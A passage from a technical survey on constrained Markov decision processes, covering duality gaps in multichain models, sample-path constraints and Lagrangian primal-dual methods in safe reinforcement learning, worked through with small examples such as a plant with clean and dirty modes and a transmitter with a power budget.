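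A constraint that isn't binding adds no randomisation, because its slack, the amount by which the average exceeds the threshold, is itself a positive unknown and takes one of the $k+m$ places. If the operator could accept a machine that is broken 40 per cent of the time, the optimal policy would be "always hard", without randomising.

With no constraints, $m=0$ and the count leaves exactly one action in each visited state. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note printed directly after Manne's article, proved this case mainly from the properties of linear programmes. Kolesar (1967) anticipated the one-coin result in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, which studied ageing equipment under a bound on the probability of failure in service. He showed that a randomised control-limit rule is optimal. Under this rule, the operator keeps the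 equipment while its wear is below some level, replaces it above that level, and tosses a coin at the level itself.

The theorem guarantees an optimal policy with few randomisations, but other optimal policies may have more, so the choice of algorithm matters. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and therefore returns a policy with few randomisations. An interior-point method may stop in the middle of a face of optimal solutions, where the corresponding policy can randomise in many states without increasing the reward. The bound on the number of randomisations does not depend on the number of states, and *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends it, under very general conditions, to models with countably many states.

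An operator may not want to toss coins. Ross showed that, with one constraint, a round-robin rule is also optimal. This rule needs no randomness but changes over time. In each group of eight visits to Good, the operator could run the machine hard on three and gently on five. On average a group contains $3\times0.5+5\times0.1=2$ breakdowns, so there are two broken steps for every eight good ones, and the machine is again broken for 0.2 of the time and earns 0.6 per step. Ross conjectured that a "steering" policy is also optimal. Its choices depend on the entire past, but it needs hardly more storage than a deterministic stationary policy.

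## Models with several recurrent classes: results from 1984 to 2005

When a policy can have several recurrent classes, the linear programme may return time fractions that no stationary policy produces. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can get back from one class to another.

### One plant, two models

Suppose a plant can run a clean process or a dirty one. A day of clean running has $g=1$ and earns nothing. A day of dirty running earns $r=1$ and has $g=0$. The plant starts clean, and in the long run it must run clean at least half the time, so $b=1/2$. Converting it from clean to dirty takes one day, on which $r=g=0$. In the one-way model the conversion is permanent. In the two-way model the manager can also convert the plant back, which takes another day with $r=g=0$:

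one-way: ↻ clean → dirty ↻

two-way: ↻ clean ⇄ dirty ↻

In the one-way plant, a stationary policy converts a clean plant with the same probability $p$ every day. If $p=0$, the plant stays clean forever, with $J_g=1$ and $J_r=0$. If $p$ is positive, however small, the plant eventually converts and then runs dirty forever, with $J_g=0$ and $J_r=1$. Only $p=0$ meets the limit, so the best stationary gain is 0.

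The dual function compares these two outcomes:

$$D(\lambda)=\max\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2},\ 1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

Its minimum is 1/2, at $\lambda=1$, so the duality gap is 1/2. The Slater condition holds, since never converting satisfies the constraint with a margin of 1/2. Such a margin guarantees strong duality in convex problems, but the achievable set here consists of two separate points. The gap grows as the limit gets looser. For any $b$ strictly between 0 and 1, the dual minimum is $1-b$, while the best stationary gain stays at 0. If the plant has to run clean only 1 per cent of the time, the dual value is 0.99.

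The manager can earn the dual value of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin on the first day, converting the plant if it comes up heads, and otherwise leaving it clean for ever. The expected clean time and the expected reward are then both 1/2. This policy is not stationary, because a manager whose plant is clean on the second day has to remember that the coin has already been tossed.

Now let the manager convert back. Yu and colleagues work out this two-way example, which they adapt from one that Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*, gave without rewards. Write $x$ for the fraction of time spent running clean, $z$ for running dirty, $c$ for converting to dirty and $d$ for converting back. The balance equation for the clean state is $x+c=x+d$, so $c=d$, and since the fractions sum to one,

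$$c=\frac{1-x-z}{2}.$$

The pair $(x,z)$ therefore determines the whole flow, and the flow polytope is the triangle $x\ge0$, $z\ge0$, $x+z\le1$. Its corners are $(1,0)$ for "always clean", $(0,1)$ for "always dirty" and $(0,0)$ for "convert every day".

Let a stationary policy convert a clean plant with probability $p_1$ and a dirty one with probability $p_2$. If both are positive, the chain has one recurrent class, and

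$$x=\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1+p_2},\qquad z=\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1+p_2},\qquad x+z=1-\frac{2p_1p_2}{p_1+p_2}<1.$$

Conversely, any point with $x+z<1$ has $c>0$, and the policy with $p_1=c/(x+c)$ and $p_2=c/(z+c)$ produces it. On the remaining edge, $x+z=1$, the plant spends none of its time converting. A stationary policy reaches this edge only by never converting in one of the two states. Setting $p_1=0$ gives the point $(1,0)$, and setting $p_1>0$ and $p_2=0$ gives $(0,1)$. The achievable set is therefore the whole triangle except the points strictly between these two corners, so it is not convex.

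The linear programme maximises $z$ subject to $x\ge1/2$, and its optimum, $(1/2,1/2)$, lies on the missing edge. A stationary policy that satisfies the constraint either never converts and earns 0, or has $x+z<1$ and so earns less than 1/2. Stationary policies can have $x=1/2$ and $z$ arbitrarily close to 1/2, so their supremum is 1/2, but none attains it.

The only new corner is "convert every day", which contributes the line $-\lambda/2$ to the dual function. That line never lies above the other two, so $D(\lambda)$ is the same as for the one-way plant.

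| | One-way plant | Two-way plant |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable set from a clean start | Two separate points | A triangle without the inside of one edge |
| Best stationary gain within the limit | 0 | 1/2, approached but not attained |
| Expected gain with one coin toss on the first day | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Minimum of the dual function | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Duality gap | 1/2 | 0 |

Nobody could tell the two plants apart by computing $D(\lambda)$, however accurately. One has to look at the transitions.

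### A linear programme that knows where the process starts

*Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, a short note that predates the work of the 1980s, already dropped the assumption of one recurrent class. It gives an algorithm based on Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which splits a large linear programme into smaller ones and coordinates their solutions. Hordijk and Kallenberg (1984) later treated the general case in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*.

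A defect of the flow polytope in multichain models is that its equations do not contain the start state. For the one-way plant, the balance equation of the clean state forces the time spent converting to be zero, which leaves the segment $x+z=1$ whether the plant starts clean or dirty. A plant that starts dirty can never run clean, so no policy meets the limit from that state, yet the programme over the flow polytope still returns 1/2.

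A second set of unknowns $y(s,a)\ge0$ repairs this. According to Kallenberg, Denardo and Fox proposed the enlarged programme in 1968 for problems without constraints. It keeps the balance equations for $q$ and adds, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a q(s,a)+\sum_a y(s,a)-\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,y(s',a')=\mu(s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. Loosely, $y$ records the traffic on the way from the start to wherever the process settles, and the equation requires the final share of each state to equal its initial share plus net arrivals. For the one-way plant the new equations reduce to

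$$x+y_{\text{convert}}=\mu(\text{clean}),\qquad z=\mu(\text{dirty})+y_{\text{convert}},$$

so for a plant that starts clean $y_{\text{convert}}$ is the probability that it ever converts. From a clean start the optimum is $x=z=y_{\text{convert}}=1/2$, which is the coin toss. From a dirty start the equations force $x=0$, and the programme correctly has no solution that meets the limit.

Deriving a policy from the solution is harder. The unichain method, which divides each action's time by the state's total, doesn't determine an action in states that are assigned no time. When there are several recurrent classes, an arbitrary choice in those states can make the policy suboptimal, even without a constraint. For example, if the two-way plant had no limit, the programme would assign all the time to dirty running and none to the clean state. If the manager then chose "stay clean" in the clean state,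 a plant that started there would earn nothing for ever.

For models in which every state can reach every other, Kallenberg describes a simple search that avoids the trap. It starts with the set of states that have positive time, then repeatedly adds a state with an action that may lead into the set, and assigns that action to the state. For general models without constraints, Hordijk and Kallenberg had shown in 1979 that the $y$ unknowns can be used for the same purpose. Wherever a corner solution assigns no time to a state, an action with positive $y$ is a right choice.

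With a constraint, the division itself can fail to give an optimal policy. At the optimum for the one-way plant, all the time in the clean state is spent running clean, so the division gives the rule "never convert". That policy earns 0, although the programme's value, 1/2, is correct. The two-way plant gives the same rule and the same loss, and the programme's value is again correct.

After solving, it is easy to check whether the policy obtained by division has a single recurrent class. If it does, its stationary distribution is unique, so the policy reproduces the solution and is optimal. If it has several classes, the long-run fractions depend on which class the process enters, and the policy may not be optimal.

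The corner-counting argument that few randomisations are needed doesn't extend to the larger programme either. Kallenberg gives an unconstrained model with three states in which state 3 alternates with either state 1 or state 2, and both cycles earn an average of 2.5 per step. One optimal corner solution gives positive time to both actions in state 3, though using either action alone would also be optimal.

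Hordijk and Kallenberg concluded that in the general multichain case an optimal policy is randomised and nonstationary. They gave an algorithm to compute one and sufficient conditions for a stationary policy to be optimal. Kallenberg (1983) had already stated in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* that a stationary optimal policy may not exist, but that in many cases one can be found. He knew of no technique other than linear programming for such problems. Beutler and Ross published their multiplier method for one constraint in 1985.

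The nonstationary policies need surprisingly little memory. Kallenberg's optimal policies are memoryless in the sense that they use only the current state and the date. To see why this is enough, suppose the agent chooses one of several deterministic policies at random at the start and follows it for ever. This produces some probability $\mu_t(s,a)$ of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$. Now let another agent choose action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ with probability

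$$\pi_t(a|s)=\frac{\mu_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu_t(s,a')}.$$

Both agents start in the same state, and if their state probabilities match at step $t$, they also match at step $t+1$. All their expected averages are therefore equal, even though the second agent does not remember the draw. In the plant example, the second agent converts with probability 1/2 on the first day and with probability 0 on every later day.

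Random choices among deterministic policies also cover everything that general policies can do on average. Mannor and Tsitsiklis recall a theorem from Puterman's textbook by which the long-run expected fractions available from a given start, under any policy for which they exist, are exactly the weighted averages of those of the deterministic stationary policies. Call this set $\mathcal C$. It is a polytope, so linear programming duality applies to it:

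$$\max_{q\in\mathcal C,\ g^\top q\ge b} r^\top q=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal C}\big[r^\top q+\lambda(g^\top q-b)\big]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}D(\lambda).$$

The last equality holds because a linear function on $\mathcal C$ has its maximum at a corner, and every corner of $\mathcal C$ belongs to a deterministic stationary policy. So in any finite model in which some policy meets the limit, the minimum of the dual function equals the best expected gain over *all* policies. With one constraint, randomly choosing once, at the start, between two deterministic policies achieves this gain. A duality gap is the expected gain lost by restricting the agent to stationary policies.

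In practice, a policy that eventually stops changing may be preferable. Krass and Vrieze (2002), in *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, show how to reach any feasible target with two stationary policies and one switch between them at a random time. For the one-way plant, the two policies can be "convert with probability 1/2" and "never convert", with the switch fixed after the first day.

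### Limits on every run

The coin toss meets the plant's limit only in expectation. Half of all plants run clean forever, and the other half run dirty forever and miss the limit completely. This may be acceptable if a company owns a thousand such plants and the limit applies to their combined output, but it is not acceptable for somebody who lives next to one of them.

Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, studied the stricter requirement that the time-average cost stay within the limit with probability one. They still maximised the expected average reward, but only over policies that meet this sample-path constraint. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent for some models, such as unichain models under stationary policies, but in many other problems they lead to different optimal policies.

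With the sample-path constraint, the one-way plant has value 0. Any policy with a positive chance of converting has a positive chance of running dirty forever, so the manager must never convert. In this example, the duality gap of 1/2 equals the value lost by requiring every single plant to meet the limit. The two-way plant still has value 1/2, because a manager who can convert back can divide the time evenly within each run.

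Ross and Varadarajan point out that under the expected constraint, a model may not have even a nearly optimal stationary policy. The one-way plant is an example. For the sample-path constraint, they proved that if some policy meets it in a communicating model, where every state can reach every other, then nearly optimal stationary policies exist. They also gave a linear programming algorithm to construct them. Their 1991 paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, extended the existence result to all finite models.

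The proof for the general case splits the states into maximal recurrent classes and a set of transient states. The classes are the largest groups of states within which the agent can stay forever and move freely. Every run eventually settles in one of them, and because the constraint applies to each run, the run must meet it there. One can therefore solve a communicating problem inside each class, rule out the classes where the constraint cannot be met, and treat the best gain of each remaining class as the reward for settling in it. Choosing which class to head for is then an unconstrained problem, so a deterministic policy solves it.

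An expected constraint can't be split by group in this way, because a low cost in one group can offset a high cost in another. Suppose a lottery assigns a driver for life to either a flat route or a mountain route, with probability 1/2 each. On the flat route, her reward and cost are 0 whatever she does. On the mountain route, she can drive fast, with reward 1 and cost 1 per day, or slowly, with reward 0 and cost 0. Her average cost may be at most 1/2.

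Before the lottery, the best plan under the expected constraint is to drive fast every day if she gets the mountain route. This plan has expected cost 1/2 and expected reward 1/2. But once she is on the mountain route, its average cost is 1, so she would have to give it up if she applied the same budget again at that point.

This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from the state it has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that with expected constraints a multichain model may have a unique optimal policy that violates the principle, and that sample-path constraints do not have this drawback. Under a sample-path constraint, the driver would drive fast on half of her days on the mountain route. This lowers her expected reward before the lottery to 1/4, but she has no reason to change the plan after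 the lottery.

The driver's fast plan is stationary, so stationary policies can also take advantage of an expected constraint when the mixing comes from chance rather than from the policy. *Markov control processes with pathwise constraints* (2010) later extended the sample-path theory from finite models to very general state spaces and unbounded rewards, solving the sample-path problem by way of the expected one.

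### The achievable set under general policies

Mannor and Tsitsiklis came to the subject from adaptive control and reinforcement learning. They wanted to know which long-run fractions a learning algorithm can produce, given that its behaviour changes over time and its policy is therefore not stationary. For weakly communicating models, the answer is every point of the flow polytope $\mathcal P$, from every start state.

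Their proof takes any $q$ in $\mathcal P$ and first lets the process start at random, in state $s$ with probability $\sum_a q(s,a)$. The policy obtained by normalizing $q$ in each state preserves this distribution, so it produces $q$. To replace the random start with a fixed one, the proof shows that general policies can produce the same points from every start. If they could produce some point from one start but not from another, a hyperplane would separate that point from the convex set of points they can produce from the other start. With the hyperplane's coefficients as rewards, the best gains from the two starts would differ. This is impossible because, in a weakly communicating model, the best gain is the same from every start for every reward function.

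The result fails without weak communication. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an example with two absorbing states and no decisions to make. The balance equations allow any division of time between the two states, but the starting state determines the actual division.

They then strengthened the result from expected fractions to the fractions in each run. For the two-way plant with target $(1/2,1/2)$, their schedule depends only on the date. It alternates between the states in blocks that get one day longer each time: one day clean, two dirty, three clean, four dirty and so on. The share of time in each state approaches 1/2. The first million days contain about 1,414 blocks, so conversions take up about 0.14 per cent of the time, and this share keeps falling towards zero. Every plant operated this way meets the limit in the long run and earns 1/2.

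The general construction follows the same idea. Let $\pi$ be the policy obtained from $q$ by division, and let $\alpha_i$ be the share of time that $q$ assigns to its $i$-th recurrent class. In round $k$, the agent visits the classes one after another and follows $\pi$ for about $2\alpha_i k$ steps in class $i$, each time resuming from the state where it last left that class. Round $k$ takes at least about $2k$ steps, so $T$ steps contain at most about $\sqrt T$ rounds, and the travelling between classes takes a vanishing share of the time. For the observed fractions $\hat q_T$ after $T$ steps, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that

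$$\Pr\big(\lVert \hat q_T-q\rVert\ge\varepsilon\big)\le c_0\,e^{-c_1\varepsilon^2T}\quad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0,$$

with positive constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ that may depend on $q$. They expected that one could choose a rate that works for all $q$ at once. *Fast convergence to state-action frequency polytopes for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) later derived bounds on the speed of convergence that do not depend on the limit point, using policies with a single recurrent class.

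A companion theorem, which needs no assumption about how the states connect, shows that under every policy the probability that $\hat q_T$ is at least $\varepsilon$ away from $\mathcal P$ also falls exponentially in $T$. Even an adaptive policy is therefore unlikely to beat the optimal value of the linear programme by a fixed margin over a long run.

These theorems concern general policies. The paper discusses stationary policies in Remark 3.2, which is one sentence long. According to the remark, in weakly communicating models randomised stationary policies attain the relative interior of $\mathcal P$ (the polytope without its outer faces), deterministic ones attain the corners, and some other boundary points may require a nonstationary policy or a random start. The triangle of the two-way plant fits this description, since stationary policies achieve its interior, its corners and two of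 its edges, but not the third edge.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis did not prove the remark or draw any conclusion from it about duality, which was not their subject. But it contains the geometric facts that Yu and colleagues proved in 2026 and used to derive strong duality for one constraint.

A second constraint can bring the gap back, even in a weakly communicating model. Suppose the regulator of the two-way plant also requires the long-run fraction of days spent converting to be 0. Let $g_2$ be 1 on days when the plant runs, clean or dirty, and 0 on days when it converts, and require its average to be at least 1. Only points on the edge $x+z=1$ qualify, and stationary policies achieve only its two ends. "Always dirty" violates the first limit, so the best stationary gain is 0. The block schedule satisfies both limits and earns 1/2. Since the dual value is the optimum over all policies, it is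 also 1/2, and the gap is 1/2, as for the one-way plant. The gap arises because the two limits together exclude the inside of the triangle and leave only part of an edge, on which stationary policies achieve little. If the regulator allowed conversions on even a tiny fraction of days, the best stationary gain would again be close to 1/2.

### Checking which class a model belongs to

The dual function is the same for both plants, so anyone using it needs another way to tell which kind of model it came from. In 2002 Kallenberg gave polynomial-time algorithms for recognizing several model classes, including weakly communicating models, and asked whether one also exists for checking the unichain condition. Tsitsiklis answered this question by proving that checking the condition is NP-hard.

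The earlier test for weak communication uses a policy that gives every action positive probability. If this policy has a single recurrent class, we must still check whether the states outside it are transient under every policy. The elimination that checks Beutler and Ross's condition can also check this. Applied to the outside states, it removes all of them exactly when the model is weakly communicating, because some policy can stay for ever in any set that remains. With $n$ states this takes at most $n$ rounds. For the one-way plant, the recurrent class is the dirty state, and the clean state remains because the manager can keep the plant clean, so the model is not weakly communicating. For the two-way plant, both states are in the recurrent class, so there are no states to remove and the model is weakly communicating.

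The hardness result concerns the worst case, and some models are easy to check. Tsitsiklis mentions that models with deterministic transitions can be checked in polynomial time. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives polynomial algorithms for models in which some state is recurrent under every deterministic policy or has an action that makes it absorbing. The second case covers both plants, since the manager can stay in the dirty state for ever. In that case the question is whether the agent can start in another state and avoid this one for ever. If it can, some policy has two recurrent classes, one made up of the absorbing state and another that never reaches it.

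Violating the unichain condition is a much smaller problem than violating weak communication. With one constraint, the two-way plant loses only the attainment of the optimum, while the one-way plant loses half a unit of reward per day. Tsitsiklis nevertheless calls the unichain condition the natural one for the structure of constrained optimal policies. He says that whenever it fails, one can choose costs and a constraint so that every optimal policy that depends only on the state and the date is nonstationary.

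This claim is right for weakly communicating models, but taken literally it is too strong, since a model with two absorbing states and one action everywhere has only one policy, which is stationary. To see why it holds for weakly communicating models, take a deterministic policy with two recurrent classes and start in one of them. Let $g$ be 1 when the agent follows this policy in the starting class, let $r$ be 1 when it follows it in the other class, let both be 0 otherwise, and set $b=1/2$. General policies can earn 1/2 by dividing their time between the classes. A stationary policy could earn as much only by following the given policy in both classes, but then it would never leave the starting class.

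## Lagrangian methods in safe reinforcement learning since 2005

The linear programmes require the transition probabilities. A robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't know them, so it can't write down the balance equations. But it can still act and measure its averages, which are enough to search for the multiplier $\lambda$.

### The primal-dual loop

The usual algorithm starts with any policy and $\lambda=0$, and repeats three steps:

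1. Improve the policy for the combined reward $r+\lambda g$, using any ordinary reinforcement learning method.
2. Run the policy and estimate its long-run average of $g$, written $\hat J_g$.
3. Set $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(b-\hat J_g)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

If the policy falls short of the threshold, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, which gives $g$ more weight in the next round; if the policy exceeds the threshold, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$. Such algorithms are called primal-dual because they adjust the policy (the primal variable) and $\lambda$ (the dual variable) together.

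The third step is gradient descent on the dual function $D(\lambda)$. A small change in $\lambda$ affects $D$ directly, because $\lambda$ multiplies the slack, and indirectly, because the best policy changes. The indirect effect is zero to first order, since the policy already sits at a maximum. Economists call this the envelope theorem. It gives

$$D'(\lambda)=J_g^{\pi_\lambda}-b,$$

where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at $\lambda$, except at the values of $\lambda$ where policies with different averages tie. So the agent gets the slope of $D$ from one measured average, without a model.

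Finding the best policy before every change of $\lambda$ would take too long. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, used the envelope theorem to analyse an algorithm that updates $\lambda$, a critic and an actor at the same time but at different speeds. The critic estimates how good each state is under the present policy, and the actor shifts the policy towards better actions. According to Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, this was the first actor-critic algorithm for constrained problems with long-run average costs. Borkar proved that it converges when the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state.

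An ordinary actor-critic algorithm needs to update the critic faster than the actor. With a constraint, the multiplier $\lambda$ is updated more slowly than both, so the policy stays close to the best one for the current $\lambda$. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the usual conditions on the step sizes $\eta_\lambda(k)$ and $\eta_\theta(k)$ of the multiplier and the policy. Each sequence has an infinite sum, so the updates can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so the noise averages out. The ratio $\eta_\lambda(k)/\eta_\theta(k)$ tends to zero. The choice $\eta_\lambda(k)=1/k$ and $\eta_\theta(k)=k^{-0.6}$ meets all of these conditions.

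Panda and Bhatnagar showed that, when the critic is a linear function of state features, their algorithms need about $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a point where the squared gradient of the Lagrangian is at most $\varepsilon$. This matches an earlier bound for an unconstrained two-speed algorithm, so the constraint does not worsen the rate in this analysis. However, a point with a small gradient need not be near the optimum, and the proof assumes an ergodic model.

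Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the loop finds the right multiplier by violating the constraint and then correcting the policy, which works only if the agent can return to the states it left. In the one-way plant, the best policy at $\lambda=0$ converts the plant to dirty running, and no later change in $\lambda$ can reverse this.

### A torque limit for simulated robots

A neural-network critic learns from a recursion in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A limit on average torque over an episode doesn't fit this recursion. In reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), Tessler and colleagues therefore trained the actor and the critic on the discounted sum of $r-\lambda\cdot\text{cost}$, but updated $\lambda$ from measurements of the original average.

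This division of labour avoids the failure in the pump example, where a policy met the discounted budget but leaked for ever. As long as the measured average exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ keeps rising, whatever the discounted cost is. If every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original constraint, the convergence theorem guarantees a policy within the limit, but not necessarily the best one.

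Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots, whose average torque had to stay below 25 per cent. They compared it with fixed multipliers, chosen in advance. Each entry gives the final torque and the reward:

| Robot | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
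| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

With a fixed multiplier of 0.1, the humanoid exceeds the limit and the cheetah gets no reward, which is a good reason to adapt $\lambda$ to the task. RCPO ends within the limit on three robots and slightly above it on the other three.

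RCPO's rewards are less convincing. On Walker2d, the agent without any penalty met the limit and earned 3,364, so the constrained optimum is at least that high. RCPO earned 592 and used slightly more torque. On Ant, it used only 15.2 per cent torque, against a limit of 25 per cent. These results show how far a deep-learning version of the loop can end up from the optimum that duality describes, but they are not evidence against duality itself.

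### Zero duality gap for discounted problems

Convergence to a policy within the limit does not show how much reward the agent gives up. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) addressed this question for discounted rewards in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They proved that if rewards are bounded and the Slater condition holds, the maximum of the Lagrangian at the best multipliers equals the highest reward achievable under the constraints. The result covers continuous states and actions and any number of constraints.

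With one constraint, let $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_g(\pi)$ be a policy's discounted sums of $r$ and $g$, and let $F(\xi)$ be the best achievable $V_r$ when the threshold on $V_g$ is $b+\xi$ instead of $b$. The main step of the proof is to show that $F$ is concave.

Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be optimal policies at $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. Each has a discounted occupation measure, in which a visit at step $t$ has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^t$. The set of these measures is convex, so some stationary policy has the measure halfway between the two. Both sums are linear in the measure, so this policy meets the halfway threshold and its reward is the average of the two rewards. Hence $F$ at the midpoint is at least the average of $F(\xi_1)$ and $F(\xi_2)$. The same argument works for any other weighted average.

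A concave function has a tangent line at $\xi=0$ that never falls below it. Since a stricter threshold can't increase the reward, the tangent has some slope $-\lambda^*\le0$. The Slater condition ensures that the slope is finite, because it makes $F$ finite on both sides of zero. Now let $\pi$ be any policy, and set $\xi=V_g(\pi)-b$. The policy meets its own threshold, so

$$V_r(\pi)\ \le\ F(\xi)\ \le\ F(0)-\lambda^*\big(V_g(\pi)-b\big).$$

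Moving the last term to the left shows that no policy's Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ exceeds $F(0)$, the constrained optimum. So $D(\lambda^*)\le F(0)$, and weak duality gives the opposite inequality. Paternain and colleagues take this second half of the argument from the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a standard result.

Nothing in the proof refers to recurrent classes. In a finite model, the reason is visible in the balance equations for discounted measures $\rho$ and start distribution $\mu$:

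$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\beta)\,\mu(s)+\beta\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

At each step, a share $1-\beta$ of the weight returns to the start distribution. For a given policy, these equations have exactly one solution, however the states connect. With long-run averages, the lack of a unique solution broke the correspondence between the linear programme and its policies.

The one-way plant shows that the theorem does not carry over to average rewards. With discounting, the best stationary policy that satisfies the constraint converts a clean plant with probability $(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)$ each day, about 0.0099 for $\beta=0.99$. It earns $\beta/2$, which is also the minimum of the discounted dual function, so there is no duality gap. As $\beta$ tends to 1, this optimum tends to 1/2, but the best long-run gain under the constraint is 0.

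### The price of a neural network

The theorem covers all policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies $\varepsilon$-universal if, for every policy, the family contains one whose action probabilities in each state differ from that policy's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. Discounting limits how much these differences can build up over an infinite horizon, so the occupation measures of the two policies differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$.

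From this they derive a bound on $D_\theta^*$, the minimum of the dual function over the restricted family. It lies below the true optimum by at most

$$\big(B_0+\lVert\lambda_\varepsilon^*\rVert_1B\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}.$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the constraint functions, and $\lambda_\varepsilon^*$ is the optimal multiplier for slightly stricter thresholds. With $\beta=0.99$, a policy error of 0.001 becomes 0.1 before the other factor is applied. The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ tends to 1, and no better argument can remove this growth in general. In the one-way plant, for example, "never convert" and "convert with probability 0.0001" are almost the same policy, but their gains differ by 1.

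They illustrated the effect in a grid world with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The gap vanished when they solved the policy step exactly and grew when they forced neighbouring cells to share a policy. With the coarsest grouping, the agent never learned to reach the goal.

They also admit that most networks in use aren't universal in the required sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A network that outputs a single action has the same restriction as the transmitter that may not randomise, which had a gap of 0.15. The bound also applies only to the dual value, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy at the end of training is within the limit.

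### Why the last policy may be the wrong one

The transmitter makes a good test of the loop, because we know the answer: $\lambda^*=0.6$, with high power a quarter of the time. Start at $\lambda=0$, use a step size of 0.5, and choose the best power level exactly in each round. High power has $g=0$, so it raises $\lambda$ by $0.5\times0.75=0.375$. Low power has $g=1$ and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.125. From the fifth round on, the loop repeats a cycle of four:

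| $\lambda$ | Best action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | High power | 1 | 1 |
| 0.875 | Low power | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.750 | Low power | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.625 | Low power | 0.4 | 0 |

Over a cycle, the average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is 0.55, which match the constrained optimum, but no round uses an optimal policy. An engineer who stops the algorithm and installs the latest policy gets a transmitter that either uses four times its budget or leaves budget unused. A smaller step size keeps $\lambda$ closer to 0.6, but the algorithm still switches between the same two policies.

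Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a case with average rewards in which the right multipliers carry no information at all. An agent patrols three places, connected as

↻ R1 ⇄ R0 ⇄ R2 ↻.

The agent is rewarded for time in R0, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row, but must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and a third in R2. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 is optimal. The Lagrangian assigns a multiplier to each of the two requirements, so time in R0 is worth 1 and time in R1 or R2 is worth the corresponding multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to R0 whenever it can. If the larger multiplier exceeds 1, the agent moves to the corresponding place and stays there. The optimal multipliers both equal 1, which makes time in every place worth the same, so *every* policy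 maximises the Lagrangian.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite the theorem for discounted problems to support their claim that this example has no duality gap. That theorem doesn't apply to average-reward problems, but the claim is correct because, with both multipliers at 1, the Lagrangian is 1/3 for every policy, and 1/3 is also the constrained optimum.

The oldest remedy is to average over the rounds. The average of the policies may satisfy the limit even if the last policy doesn't, but one has to average the time fractions rather than the action probabilities. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to average the policies and draw actions from the result. Suppose the patrolling agent spends 2/3 of its rounds returning to R0 whenever it can, 1/6 staying in R1 and 1/6 staying in R2. Its time then divides equally between the three places, as required. If we average the action probabilities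 in each state, however, the agent stays in R1 with probability only 1/6 and spends about 27 per cent of its time in each of R1 and R2, which is below the limit. Averaging the time fractions and then dividing by each state's total, as in the linear programme, gives the correct probability of 1/2. The machine that ran hard with probability 0.45 instead of 3/8 had the same problem.

This is easy to fix when the states fit in a small table. With neural networks, nobody knows what fraction of time is spent in each state, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. One can save all the networks and alternate between them in long blocks, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call storing the whole sequence impractical.

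Regularisation makes the last policy itself converge. It adds a small bonus for randomness, so that each $\lambda$ has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with $\lambda$. For the transmitter, with a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of the choice, the best probability $p$ of high power satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{(0.6-\lambda)/\tau}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$ and the same step size of 0.5 that produced the endless cycle, the probability goes 0.998, 0.906, 0.266, 0.251 and settles at 0.25, while $\lambda$ settles near 0.71. The bonus moves the multiplier away from 0.6 but makes the policy recoverable. In larger models the bonus also causes randomisation where none is useful, which loses some reward, so $\tau$ has to be small.

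### The multiplier as an input to the policy

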